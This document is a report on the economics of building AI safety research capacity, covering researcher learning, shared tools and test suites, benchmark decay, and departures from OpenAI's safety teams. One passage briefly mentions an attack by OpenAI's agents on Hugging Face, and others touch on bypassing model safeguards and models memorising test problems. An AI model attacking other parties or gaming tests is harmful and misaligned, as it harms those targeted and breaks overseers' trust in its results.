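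Measuring output and measuring impact lead to different conclusions because a scientist's papers per year can change while the quality of each paper does not. Suppose a scientist writes ten papers in her first decade and thirty in her second. Each has a 1 in 40 chance of being her best, so her best paper is three times as likely to come in the second decade. Someone who looked only at her age when she wrote that paper might conclude that her ability had peaked in middle age, when she had only been publishing more.

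A constant Q is evidence against the idea that research experience compounds, but it does not rule it out. Citations compare a paper with others of its time, so if everybody's standards rise together, a scientist who improves at the same pace will show no improvement. The physicists all had long publishing careers, so the sample leaves out people who quit because they were not getting better. Their records also begin with a first publication, after much of the learning in a PhD has happened. Citations are also a poor guide to whether a paper reduces existential risk, which may depend more on choosing the right question.

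A researcher's best paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers she writes. If she would write forty in a full career but has time for only eight before the deadline, she has a 1 in 5 chance of writing the best of the forty. So a newcomer with a good supervisor and a good question need not treat her early projects as practice.

### The burden of knowledge

A researcher's own experience makes her faster, but other people's findings give her more to learn before she starts. Benjamin Jones (2009) called this "the burden of knowledge." When each generation has more to learn than the last, researchers can study for longer or specialize more narrowly. Narrow specialists then need larger teams to solve the same problems.

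Jones found all these trends in American patent records. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors became more specialized and less likely to switch fields, and teams grew by about 17% per decade. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that Nobel Prize winners and other great inventors did their best-known work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. Longer degrees can have other causes, but those wouldn't obviously explain why inventors also specialize more.

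The burden affects newcomers more than people already in a field, who can learn each year's findings as they appear. In the payback formula, it lengthens the lag for recruits. At the pace Jones measured, the lag would grow by only about seven months over ten years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the deadline.

The burden could grow much faster in a young field. The conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* accepted 1,282 AI safety papers in 2025, and reading them all at an hour each would take 32 full-time weeks. Most newcomers need only a fraction of these, so they specialize, which gets them to the frontier sooner but makes them harder to redirect later. This would make the early course setting Ord recommended more valuable, since mistakes about direction are harder to fix once everyone is a specialist.

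A change of methods can also reduce how much new researchers have to learn. When neural networks replaced hand-written rules in most of AI, students could skip much of the older literature, and experienced researchers lost part of their advantage.

### What AI safety researchers keep when methods change

Nobody appears to have measured how much faster or better AI safety researchers become with experience, or how much of that improvement remains when AI systems change. The field's history provides some examples, though.

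In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which they preferred. They trained a second network to predict the answers, then used its predictions to score the robots and programs during training. OpenAI later used the same basic method to make language models follow instructions. People who had learned to collect comparisons, and to notice when a program scored well without doing the task, could reuse those skills, although their knowledge of particular Atari games was of no further use.

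Interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its answers, had a harder transition. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image classifier combined detectors for simple shapes such as curves into detectors for objects such as cars. Olah and several others then turned to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They again traced how parts of the network combine into understandable mechanisms. But transformers move information between words using attention layers, which the image classifier didn't have, so the group had to work out new mathematics.

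Judging from these cases, researchers probably keep the skills that don't depend on a particular system. They can still design an experiment with a proper comparison, recognize a result that is too good to be true, abandon a failing project early and explain the findings clearly. Mathematics and statistics last too. Knowledge of which prompts get around one model's safeguards may last only until the next release. Familiarity with a particular architecture can stay useful for years and then quickly lose most of its value. The examples come from unusually successful groups, though, and researchers who failed to adapt are less likely to have written papers about it.

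Two of the older studies provide indirect evidence. Benkard found that Lockheed's experience with the original TriStar carried over only partly to a later version of the same basic aircraft. Levin and Stephan expected recently trained scientists to be the most productive because their knowledge was more up to date, but found that they generally weren't. Perhaps older scientists keep up by learning on the job, though physics in the 1970s was changing much more slowly than AI is now.

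A direct test would be to compare researchers who studied image networks before 2020 with similar people who entered the field afterward, and see which group did better work on transformers. The comparison would be imprecise because the field had only a few hundred technical researchers at the time, but it would be better than a guess.

### Direct work that also trains

In Sempere and Trammell's model, members gain no skill from direct work, and in Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, direct work uses up capacity. For a researcher in her first years, it is probably closer to the truth that direct work builds skill and capacity. This may change the recommendations drawn from the models.

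Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior researcher produces half as much per year as an established one. A year of full-time courses would raise her output to 0.75 of an established researcher's, but she would do no research that year. A year of research would produce 0.5 researcher-years and raise her output to 0.6. If her output doesn't change after the first year, the courses are better only if the deadline is more than 4.3 years away. Ignoring what she learns from research would put the break-even point at three years, so courses would wrongly look better for deadlines between 3 and 4.3 years away.

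If methods then change and she keeps only half of the skill she gained, the break-even point rises to 7.7 years. The change reduces the value of the courses more than that of the research, because the courses gave her only skill, while the year of research also produced findings.

The same correction applies to the earlier 1/g rule for when a group with a known deadline should switch to direct work. If people doing direct work also become more productive at a rate u, the best time to switch is

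ln(g / (g − u)) / u

years before the deadline. With 20% growth, this is 5.8 years if they improve by 5% a year and 6.9 years if they improve by 10%, compared with five years if they don't improve at all. If research improves people as fast as recruiting and training enlarge the group, it should never stop doing research.

When the deadline has the same chance h of arriving each year, learning by doing doesn't affect the choice between building and direct work. A researcher who improves at a rate u and leaves at a rate δ can expect to do 1/(h + δ − u) researcher-years of work. A year of building adds g times that amount. A year of direct work adds one researcher-year plus u times that amount, which comes to (h + δ)/(h + δ − u). Building is therefore better if g > h + δ, as before. Learning by doing makes direct work more valuable, but also each recruit, because she will learn on the job too.

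This assumes that everyone improves at the same rate, which is unlikely. An experienced researcher may have little left to learn from another project, while her recruits have a lot. Her time divides fairly cleanly into direct work and capacity-building, because an afternoon spent mentoring is an afternoon away from her own research. A junior researcher can rarely mentor anyone, and her own projects may be the best training available, so it would be wrong to count all her hours as only one or the other.

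If Arrow was right, running the same safety test on one model after another soon teaches people little, even if the results are useful. A manager with two projects that would reduce risk equally should give a junior researcher the less familiar one, as long as someone has time to tell the researcher when the work is going wrong.

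## Software, datasets and test suites as stored research effort

A researcher takes her skills with her when she leaves the field, but others can still use the software she wrote. Hundreds of people can use it at once, far more than any mentor could teach. Software is also less tied to a single question than a paper is, because a program that shows what happens inside a neural network can help with questions nobody had thought of when she wrote it. Building tools therefore comes closer to saving research labor than any other way of turning it into capacity. But a tool has no benefit until people use it, and somebody has to maintain it.

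### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a tool takes B researcher-years to build and m a year to maintain, and saves each of its n users s researcher-years a year. It repays its cost after

B / (n · s − m)

years of use. If n · s doesn't exceed m, it never does.

For example, suppose two researchers spend a year writing a library, so B = 2, and upkeep takes 0.5 researcher-years a year. Each user saves about a week a year, or 0.02 researcher-years. (All these numbers are invented.) With 100 users, the library saves 2 researcher-years a year, or 1.5 after upkeep. It therefore saves as much labor as it took to write after 16 months of use, or 28 months after the work began. With 50 users this takes four years of use, and with 30 users it takes twenty. With 25 users or fewer, upkeep takes at least as much labor as the library saves.

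Tools also go out of date. If the yearly saving shrinks at a rate δ, the net saving after T years of use, before subtracting B, is

n · s · (1 − e^(−δT)) / δ − m · T

The next table applies this to the library with 100 users. Its maintainers should stop once the library saves no more each year than its upkeep takes, and the last column gives the total gain or loss if they stop then.

| Rate of obsolescence (δ) | Break-even | When to stop maintaining it | Final gain, in researcher-years |
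|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | Never | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.5 years | 13.9 years | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Never | 2.8 years | −0.4 |

The time each user saves is the hardest of these numbers to measure. *May 2023 to March 2024*, a grant report from the Long-Term Future Fund (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes a disagreement about this. The fund gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit, to pay the equivalent of 1.25 full-time people for a year. The nonprofit had about 15 projects, mostly websites and similar infrastructure, so each would get about a month of work. One fund manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who had examined it in detail doubted that it was good enough. Another manager, Oliver Habryka, argued that good infrastructure often helps many people in ways that are hard to see. He is probably right,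 but people could also use this argument to defend a tool that nobody needs.

### TransformerLens after its creator moved on

TransformerLens is a software library for interpretability research. Researchers can use it to load an open language model, record its internal activity, and change or remove part of that activity while the model runs. If removing one component stops the model from completing a certain kind of sentence, that component probably matters for the task.

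Neel Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he was frustrated with the open-source tools available to independent researchers. According to its documentation, Anthropic's internal tool Garcon inspired its main features. Only people inside Anthropic could use the labor that went into Garcon until Nanda built something similar for everyone else.

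Nanda has not been involved for some time. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, took over as primary maintainer in April 2024. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he and about 20 contributors had merged around 30 proposed changes in his first month, many of which had long been waiting. Jonah Larson, who knew Meyer from an earlier job, succeeded him in February 2026. The code survived each departure, but its maintenance depended on someone knowing a suitable replacement.

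The cost of the first version is not public. In August 2023, before Meyer became maintainer, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded him $50,000 for open-source interpretability tools, according to a grant list by Zhang. In 2025 he used Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, to ask for $10,000 for two months of work on the library. That rate comes to $60,000 a year, or 0.3 researcher-years at the $200,000 per researcher-year used in earlier examples.

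A commenter on the funding request counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from METR and the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. If upkeep takes 0.3 researcher-years, or about 576 hours, each repository would need to save its authors a little over an hour a year to make up for it. Many of those repositories are probably abandoned, but if only 50 are active, saving 12 hours a year on each would be enough, which is easy to believe when the alternative is writing the same code from scratch. Most of Meyer's hours were not research labor, so the field gave up less research than these figures imply.

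Under the library's original design, Nanda and his successors had to rewrite every new type of model to fit one common structure. Researchers could then use the same code on all of them, but support for new models fell behind. In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement that leaves the original model intact and adds a thin adapter around it. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen families of models, while the new version supports 48 architectures and some 9,000 individual models. The replacement took more than a year of work.

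Changing a popular tool can also use up its users' time. Meyer found that a project written for version 1.0 might stop working with version 1.17 because developers had renamed or removed things. If a change takes two hours to adapt to in each of 500 projects, the total is 1,000 hours, or about half a researcher-year, which is more than a year of upkeep takes by the estimate above. According to the migration guide for TransformerLens, old code still runs through a compatibility layer, which should avoid most of this loss for now, but Larson intends to remove the old way of loading models in the next major version.

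### Inspect and shared ways of testing

Inspect is a framework for testing language models that the UK AI Security Institute made public in May 2024. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a researcher must give it tasks and tools, keep it away from real computers, and score the result. Inspect's documentation describes ready-made components for most of this, including grading by another model. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Inspect can also run untrusted code in several kinds of isolated environment.

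UK AISI reported that over 50 people contributed to the framework in its first year, including some from AI developers and other governments' institutes. By UK AISI's count, the number has since passed 240. Contributors are easier to count than users, but the framework also takes up their time, which goes into B and m. UK AISI hasn't said how much of its own staff's time the framework takes.

A government institute is a more reliable maintainer than one person on short grants, though a future government could cut its budget. AISI has published an *Engineering Playbook*, which explains how to build the rest of an evaluation system. That should shorten the lag for new organizations, and it would help others take over if AISI stopped.

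The evaluation framework Inspect will probably go out of date more slowly than the tests people run in it, because a harder test can use the same tools and isolated environments as the one it replaces. An evaluation team that expects its questions to go out of date can therefore still usefully put labor into the framework.

### Models and components released for study

Some tools are valuable because they stay the same, so they need very little upkeep. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a set of language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The models were all trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can download copies saved during training to study how a behavior develops and whether it depends on model size. One of the paper's case studies is gender bias. Researchers had often measured bias in finished models,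 but mostly had no way to see how training data affected it as models of different sizes learned.

Training a set of models like *Pythia* again for every study would be very wasteful. Because the models don't change, a researcher in 2026 can repeat an experiment from 2023 and compare the results directly. Their main weakness is that companies' newest models keep changing, so a result about *Pythia* may no longer apply to the systems people worry about.

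Gemma Scope has the same problem, but worse. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers train a second, smaller piece of software, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what each feature stands for.

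Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said in *Gemma Scope* that the expense of training sparse autoencoders for a whole model had limited research outside industry. Google DeepMind therefore released a large set for its Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. A researcher who could never have afforded to train them can now carry out a project that would not otherwise have happened. The formula's s would understate that gain if it counted only hours saved.

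A sparse autoencoder fits only the model whose activity it was trained on. For Gemma 3, Google had to train a new set, which it released in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the new set as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, with additional components for tracing how a model's internal representations connect to its behavior. Researchers can still test methods on Gemma 2, but they need new autoencoders to study newer models.

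A release that needs almost no upkeep saves more research time than it took to build only if n · s · D exceeds B, where n is the number of users, s is the researcher-years each user saves per year, D is the number of years the release stays useful, and B is the researcher-years spent building it. In an invented example, a set of trained components takes 5 researcher-years to produce, saves each user 0.05 researcher-years a year, and lasts 18 months before a newer model replaces it. It would need at least 67 users to meet this condition. If it lasted five years, it would break even at 20 users.

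### Tests that models outgrow

Tests of AI capabilities lose their value as the capabilities they measure improve. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

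With five tasks, each success or failure moves the score by 20 percentage points. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, its measured rate will typically be off by about 22 points, compared with 5 points if there were 100 tasks. So METR can tell that a strong model has passed the top of the scale, but not by how much.

Adding longer tasks would help only for a while. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated in June 2026 that the length of task AI can handle was doubling about every four months. At that rate, extending the suite from 16-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks would give METR another eight months. Measuring how long people take also takes more work as tasks get longer. A single human attempt at each of twenty 64-hour tasks requires 1,280 hours in total, or two-thirds of a researcher-year, on top of the time needed to design the tasks.

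SWE-bench Verified became less useful for different reasons. It gives a model real bugs from open-source software and runs automatic checks on the fixes. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after auditing 138 of its 500 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of those (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug could therefore have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could come partly from memory.

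The faulty checks had been there from the start, but they mattered little while models failed most problems. As scores rose, mistakes in the test caused a growing share of the remaining failures. Test builders should therefore set aside time to recheck the hardest problems later, as well as to write new ones.

Evaluators can still use an outgrown test to check cheaper or smaller models, and the people who wrote its tasks will probably write the next set faster. But if every new model passes the test, a safety team can learn almost nothing from it about whether the newest one is dangerous.

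### Shared cells and cheaper mice

These user counts don't measure how much research the tools caused, because people might have built substitutes or done equally good work another way. Biologists have stronger evidence from collections of cells and other living material, which laboratories use much as AI researchers use shared software.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied what happened when biological material moved into the American Type Culture Collection, the largest public collection of this kind. Important material is more likely to end up there, so simply comparing it with material held elsewhere would be misleading. They therefore looked at three collections that moved for reasons unrelated to how useful the material was. Two had been at institutes that were short of money, and a researcher gave up the third when he changed jobs.

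The three collections contained material from 108 published articles. Furman and Stern matched each with a similar article, usually from the same journal and year, and compared how citations to the two groups changed after the move. Citations to the articles whose material had moved showed no clear upward trend beforehand, then rose by 57–135%, depending on the method.

If scientists simply switched from one cell line to another, the extra citations could have been offset by fewer citations to other work. Furman and Stern checked closely related articles by the same authors and found that citations to those rose too. Simple switching is therefore unlikely, though rival researchers with different material could still have lost citations.

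Other scientists had been able to get the material before it moved, so the study is evidence more about the value of maintaining a tool and making it trustworthy than about the value of inventing one. The public collection checks that each sample is correctly labeled, which matters because HeLa, a fast-growing cell line, had contaminated dozens of others and cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Similarly, taking over a neglected software library could do more for a field than starting a new one.

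The gains from looking after a tool can take so long to arrive that a field with a close deadline can't count on them. Citations were about 40% higher soon after the move, but over 125% higher ten years later. If the increase grew steadily and the articles would otherwise have been cited equally often each year, the first three years would account for only about a fifth of the extra citations over ten years. More than 15 years passed before a biochemist used the most famous sample in the collection, a microbe from a Yellowstone hot spring, to develop a method for copying DNA, which won him a Nobel Prize.

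In *Of Mice and Academics*, Fiona Murray and colleagues found a similar effect for genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made some of these mice cheaper and easier for academic scientists to use. Afterward, more research built on the mice, and it explored a wider range of questions.

Shared collections also seem to make research money go further. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports Furman and Stern's rough calculation that these collections cut the cost per citation by a factor of ten, though citations are a poor measure of how much a paper reduces risk.

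### Faster AI, narrower research and cheaper code

A tool for making AI safer can also help companies make it more capable, which brings the deadline closer. The Long-Term Future Fund faced this problem when it paid $40,000 to turn work on steering language models into academic papers. Zhang and colleagues worried that better steering could make models more profitable and speed up their development. They had the same worry about training on human feedback, and said they often found such decisions hard. Zhang guessed that making this grant was the right decision.

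The 600 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025 do about 1.6 researcher-years of work a day, so a tool that saves ten researcher-years before the deadline is a net loss if it brings the deadline forward by more than about six days. Most tools probably have a much smaller effect, since AI companies already have good software of their own. A library for examining small open models seems fairly safe. But a technique that every developer adopts could easily bring the deadline forward by more than six days, and so could a large set of realistic tasks on which companies can train their models.

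Tools can also steer a field toward whatever they make easy. Beginners can use TransformerLens with a small model and very little computing, and the main introductory course in interpretability teaches with it. This helps bring people in, but some may choose interpretability because the first experiment is easy, even when another problem matters more. By 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund had become stricter about interpretability grants because other funders and employers were now supporting the area. Recent research successes were a large part of the reason for that support, so the software alone doesn't explain it.

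Evidence from biology suggests that shared material can widen research instead. Furman and Stern found that after the cells moved, the extra citations came from papers spanning several subjects, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. But they measured how people used particular cells, not whether scientists neglected questions for which no convenient cells existed, which is the main concern in a field as small as AI safety. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for tools in areas where few people work because getting started is hard.

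Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, raise a different question, because they make tools cheaper to build later. Waiting a year lowers the cost from B to some smaller amount B′, but loses a year of use. Building now is better if

n · s − m > B − B′

In the earlier example with 100 users, a year of use is worth 1.5 researcher-years and building takes 2. If agents will halve the labor of building within a year, waiting saves only 1 researcher-year, so the researchers should build now. If agents will cut it by 90%, waiting saves 1.8, so they should wait. After that year they should build at once, because building will take only 0.2 researcher-years and further delay can't save more than that.

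Agents can reduce s as well, since a user who could have an agent write the same program in an afternoon saves only an afternoon by downloading it. They also reduce the work needed for upkeep, which makes existing tools more worth keeping. Larson is building a system that uses Anthropic's Claude to write the first draft of the adapter for each new type of model, a task that held TransformerLens back for years.

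Other kinds of stored effort are harder to replace with code written by an AI agent. An agent can write the program that trains a sparse autoencoder, but somebody still has to pay for the computing. It can also write a new evaluation framework for every team, but if the teams measure slightly different things, nobody can compare their results. And if METR wants to know how long a person takes to do a task, it still needs people to do it, even if that takes them 64 hours.

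## Departures from OpenAI's safety teams and the length of research careers

The payback calculations have mostly assumed that 15% of researchers leave the field each year. That number is invented, and the estimated value of recruiting and mentoring depends heavily on it. OpenAI's safety researchers have been leaving publicly since early 2024, but they often carry on with the same research elsewhere, so their departures are a poor guide to how many researchers the field loses.

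### From Superalignment to the firings of October 2026

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. They gave themselves four years and planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Leike and Sutskever also urged successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it.

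The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to the promised share, according to half a dozen people who knew its work. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and then rehired him, though one said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

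Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members of their team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs at the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would emphasize testing models in development over theories about how to make future ones safe.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Kokotajlo knew the staff well, but he was a critic who had left the company, and he had to decide who counted as working on AGI safety. He also acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

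OpenAI has kept reorganizing since then. Miles Brundage left in October 2024 and said the company was dissolving the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the company doing the same with a seven-person team in early 2026. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company that summer.

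In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who runs both research and safety. Stan (2026) counted this as the second such merger in less than two years in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Axios also reported the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

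On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said in a post on X that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. David Robinson, another senior member of the safety staff, then resigned over the company's culture and its approach to developing AI, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

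This history leaves out the people OpenAI hired, which makes its safety work look as if it has been shrinking for more than two years. The three researchers it fired had all joined after the Superalignment team broke up. The public reasons for leaving are also incomplete. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company, though Altman said it had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork.

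### Where the leavers went

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same kind of research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on Kokotajlo's list of departures, followed him that August and left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. Kokotajlo went on to forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) describes the company as intending to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

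People also move in the other direction. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe earlier work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Their recruitment by OpenAI was a loss to those organizations. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

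A single attrition rate counts all these moves the same way, though the field loses different things from them. The next table separates them. "Shared context" means what colleagues know about each other's work, code and failed attempts.

| Move | Skill | Shared context | Access to models | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To another team in the same company | Kept | Partly lost | Usually kept | Often reduced |
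| To another employer, still in safety research | Kept | Mostly lost | Depends on the employer | Lost at the old company |
| Out of safety research | Lost to the field | Lost | No longer of use | Mostly lost |
| To work that raises the risk | Used for the wrong purpose | Lost | Often kept | May grow, in the wrong direction |

When OpenAI reassigned the 25 members of Superalignment, it kept all of their skills. But it broke up a group that had worked together for most of a year, and the group's claim to computing power ended. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for that claim. Such influence belongs to one person in one organization, so a replacement with the same technical ability doesn't restore it.

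Reassignment can also increase influence. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the 2026 merger in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, arguing that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. A researcher who finds a problem early can still change the design. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* also presents the opposite case, that an independent team can counterbalance people whose job is to make a model more capable. Both effects are plausible, and outsiders can't easily tell which is larger.

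Researchers usually lose more when they change employers. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. When OpenAI fired him, he kept his skill but lost the internal data and colleagues that made him useful in that role. New laboratories may not replace what such a person loses, since Fortune (2026) suggests that some have trouble getting enough chips for their research. Researchers who leave should lose less access if more companies open up to outsiders. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", though employees should not tell them about the designs of its models.

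The departures can also damage trust among people who stay. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and could no longer tell which contacts with outside experts might get them fired. The three are parties to the dispute, but the worry is reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them, because the company has not said exactly what they did.

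A safety researcher who moves to work that raises the risk can cancel out more research than she would have done in her whole career. The field does 1.6 researcher-years of work a day, so if her new work brings the deadline forward by a week, the field loses about 11 researcher-years, far more than it would have lost if she had retired.

It is often unclear whether a move belongs in this last group. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) credits Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, with work on both scaling laws and Constitutional AI. Scaling laws predict how models improve with more computing power, which helps companies build stronger models. Constitutional AI trains models to follow written principles, which helps make them behave. People who think Anthropic makes a dangerous race safer will count joining it as staying in the field, but those who think it speeds the race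 up may consider joining worse than leaving.

By Kokotajlo's estimate, 14 of 30 people left over eight months. At that pace, about 60% of the staff would leave in a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine of the 14 continued safety research elsewhere after losing three months each. OpenAI would have lost all 14 people, but the field would have lost only five, plus a little over two researcher-years.

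### How long scientists stay

In 2018 Staša Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh published a study of careers in astronomy, ecology and robotics. They measured each career from the researcher's first publication in the field to the last. Half of those who entered in the 1960s had left after about 35 years, compared with about five years for those who entered in the 2010s. If each group left at a constant rate, that rate rose from 2% a year to about 14%, which is close to the 15% in the earlier examples.

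Much of the change came from the growth of a temporary workforce. The share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors and never led a paper rose from about 25% to 60%. *Competency in invasion science* cites the study's finding that neither a scientist's early output, nor the citations to it, nor the amount of early collaboration reliably predicted a long career.

When careers are measured by publications, a scientist who joins a company and stops publishing seems to have quit research. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* uses a similar method, treating mathematicians who still publish ten years after their first paper as having probably reached a permanent post. The result also depends on who counts as having entered the field. According to *TeamTree analysis*, the large majority of authors who studied biological clocks published on them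 in only one year, usually a single article. Including all of them would make attrition look enormous, although many were probably never trained specialists in the subject.

Employment records have different gaps. *Obtaining a PhD in Portugal* traced doctoral graduates to Portugal's research institutions. Of the 3,935 who had finished at least five years earlier, 58% were working in them after five years. The figure was 75% in the earliest cohort and close to 50% in later ones, equivalent to losses of about 6% and 14% a year. But these losses include anyone who took a research job abroad. Of those who had finished twenty years earlier, 89% were working in the institutions, a higher share than after five years. Only the earliest graduates had reached twenty years, and some had presumably left and come back.

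An average departure rate hides the difference between people who were likely to leave from the start and people who were likely to stay. Suppose half of all recruits leave at 30% a year and the other half at 5% (invented rates). Half the group is gone after five years, the same as if everyone left at 14% a year. But after fifteen years 24% remain, compared with 12.5% at the constant rate. Someone who has stayed five years has a 78% chance of belonging to the group that rarely leaves, and can expect to work 6.8 of the next ten years, compared with 5.5 for a new recruit.

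Figures for the field itself are much weaker. They include the data on people leaving effective altruism that gave some support to Sempere and Trammell's 5%. People who have lost interest in a movement seldom answer its surveys, so counting only those who reply makes retention look too high, while treating everyone else as gone makes it look too low. Leaving the movement also doesn't always mean leaving the research, since an AI safety researcher can stop calling herself an effective altruist and keep her job.

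The 2024 survey of MATS alumni has the same problem with missing replies, and its range of 36% to 90% is too wide to give a useful yearly rate. It also came too early to detect people who leave in their fifth or tenth year.

### What attrition does to payback

The next table changes only the attrition rate in the invented base case, where bringing in a recruit takes half a researcher-year.

| Yearly attrition | Yield by year 3 | Yield by year 10 | Break-even | Ceiling |
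|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 1.09 | 4.6 years | 3.0 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 5.6 years | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.47 | Never | 0.5 |

At 30% attrition, the yield approaches the half-year of work put in but never reaches it. With a deadline in three years, though, even a sixfold rise in attrition reduces the yield by only a fifth.

Annual departure rates of 5% and 30% can both be correct. Suppose 30% of an organization's researchers leave each year, but most go to other safety organizations and only 5% leave the field. Recruiting would then produce a net benefit for the field within five years, but never for the organization. Each employer would prefer to hire people trained elsewhere, and employers together would train too few. This is a good reason for funders to pay for training that no single employer would find worthwhile.

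### Burnout and disagreement

Surveys suggest that poor mental health is common among researchers, although the best-known ones did not measure burnout itself. In 2017 Katia Levecque and colleagues published a survey of 3,659 PhD students in Flanders and judged about a third to be at risk of a psychiatric disorder such as depression. The risk was greater among students who had heavy job demands or whose work conflicted with family life, and it also varied with their supervisor's leadership style. These are correlations from a single survey, and struggling students may have been more or less willing than others to answer it.

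The public evidence about AI safety consists mostly of individual accounts, few of which describe exhaustion. Leike said his team had been "sailing against the wind". When Mrinank Sharma resigned as Anthropic's head of safeguards research in February 2026, he wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*). PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that safety researchers leaving OpenAI often cite changes in its culture and too little investment in safety.

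Shorter hours would probably not have kept the researchers who publicly resigned from OpenAI's safety teams, but more computing power or a larger say in decisions might have. Public resignations are a biased sample, though, because people who are worn out have less reason to publish a letter than people who leave over a principle, and may just stop applying for grants. Burnout could therefore be a much more common reason for leaving than it appears from the news.

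The evidence on treating burnout is better for doctors than for researchers. In 2016 Colin West and colleagues combined trials and other studies of doctors and found that programs to reduce burnout lowered the share who had it from 54% to 44%. Support for individuals, such as stress management training, and changes to the job, such as shorter shifts, both helped. The payback formula requires the number of people who stay but would otherwise have quit, which can't be inferred from these results.

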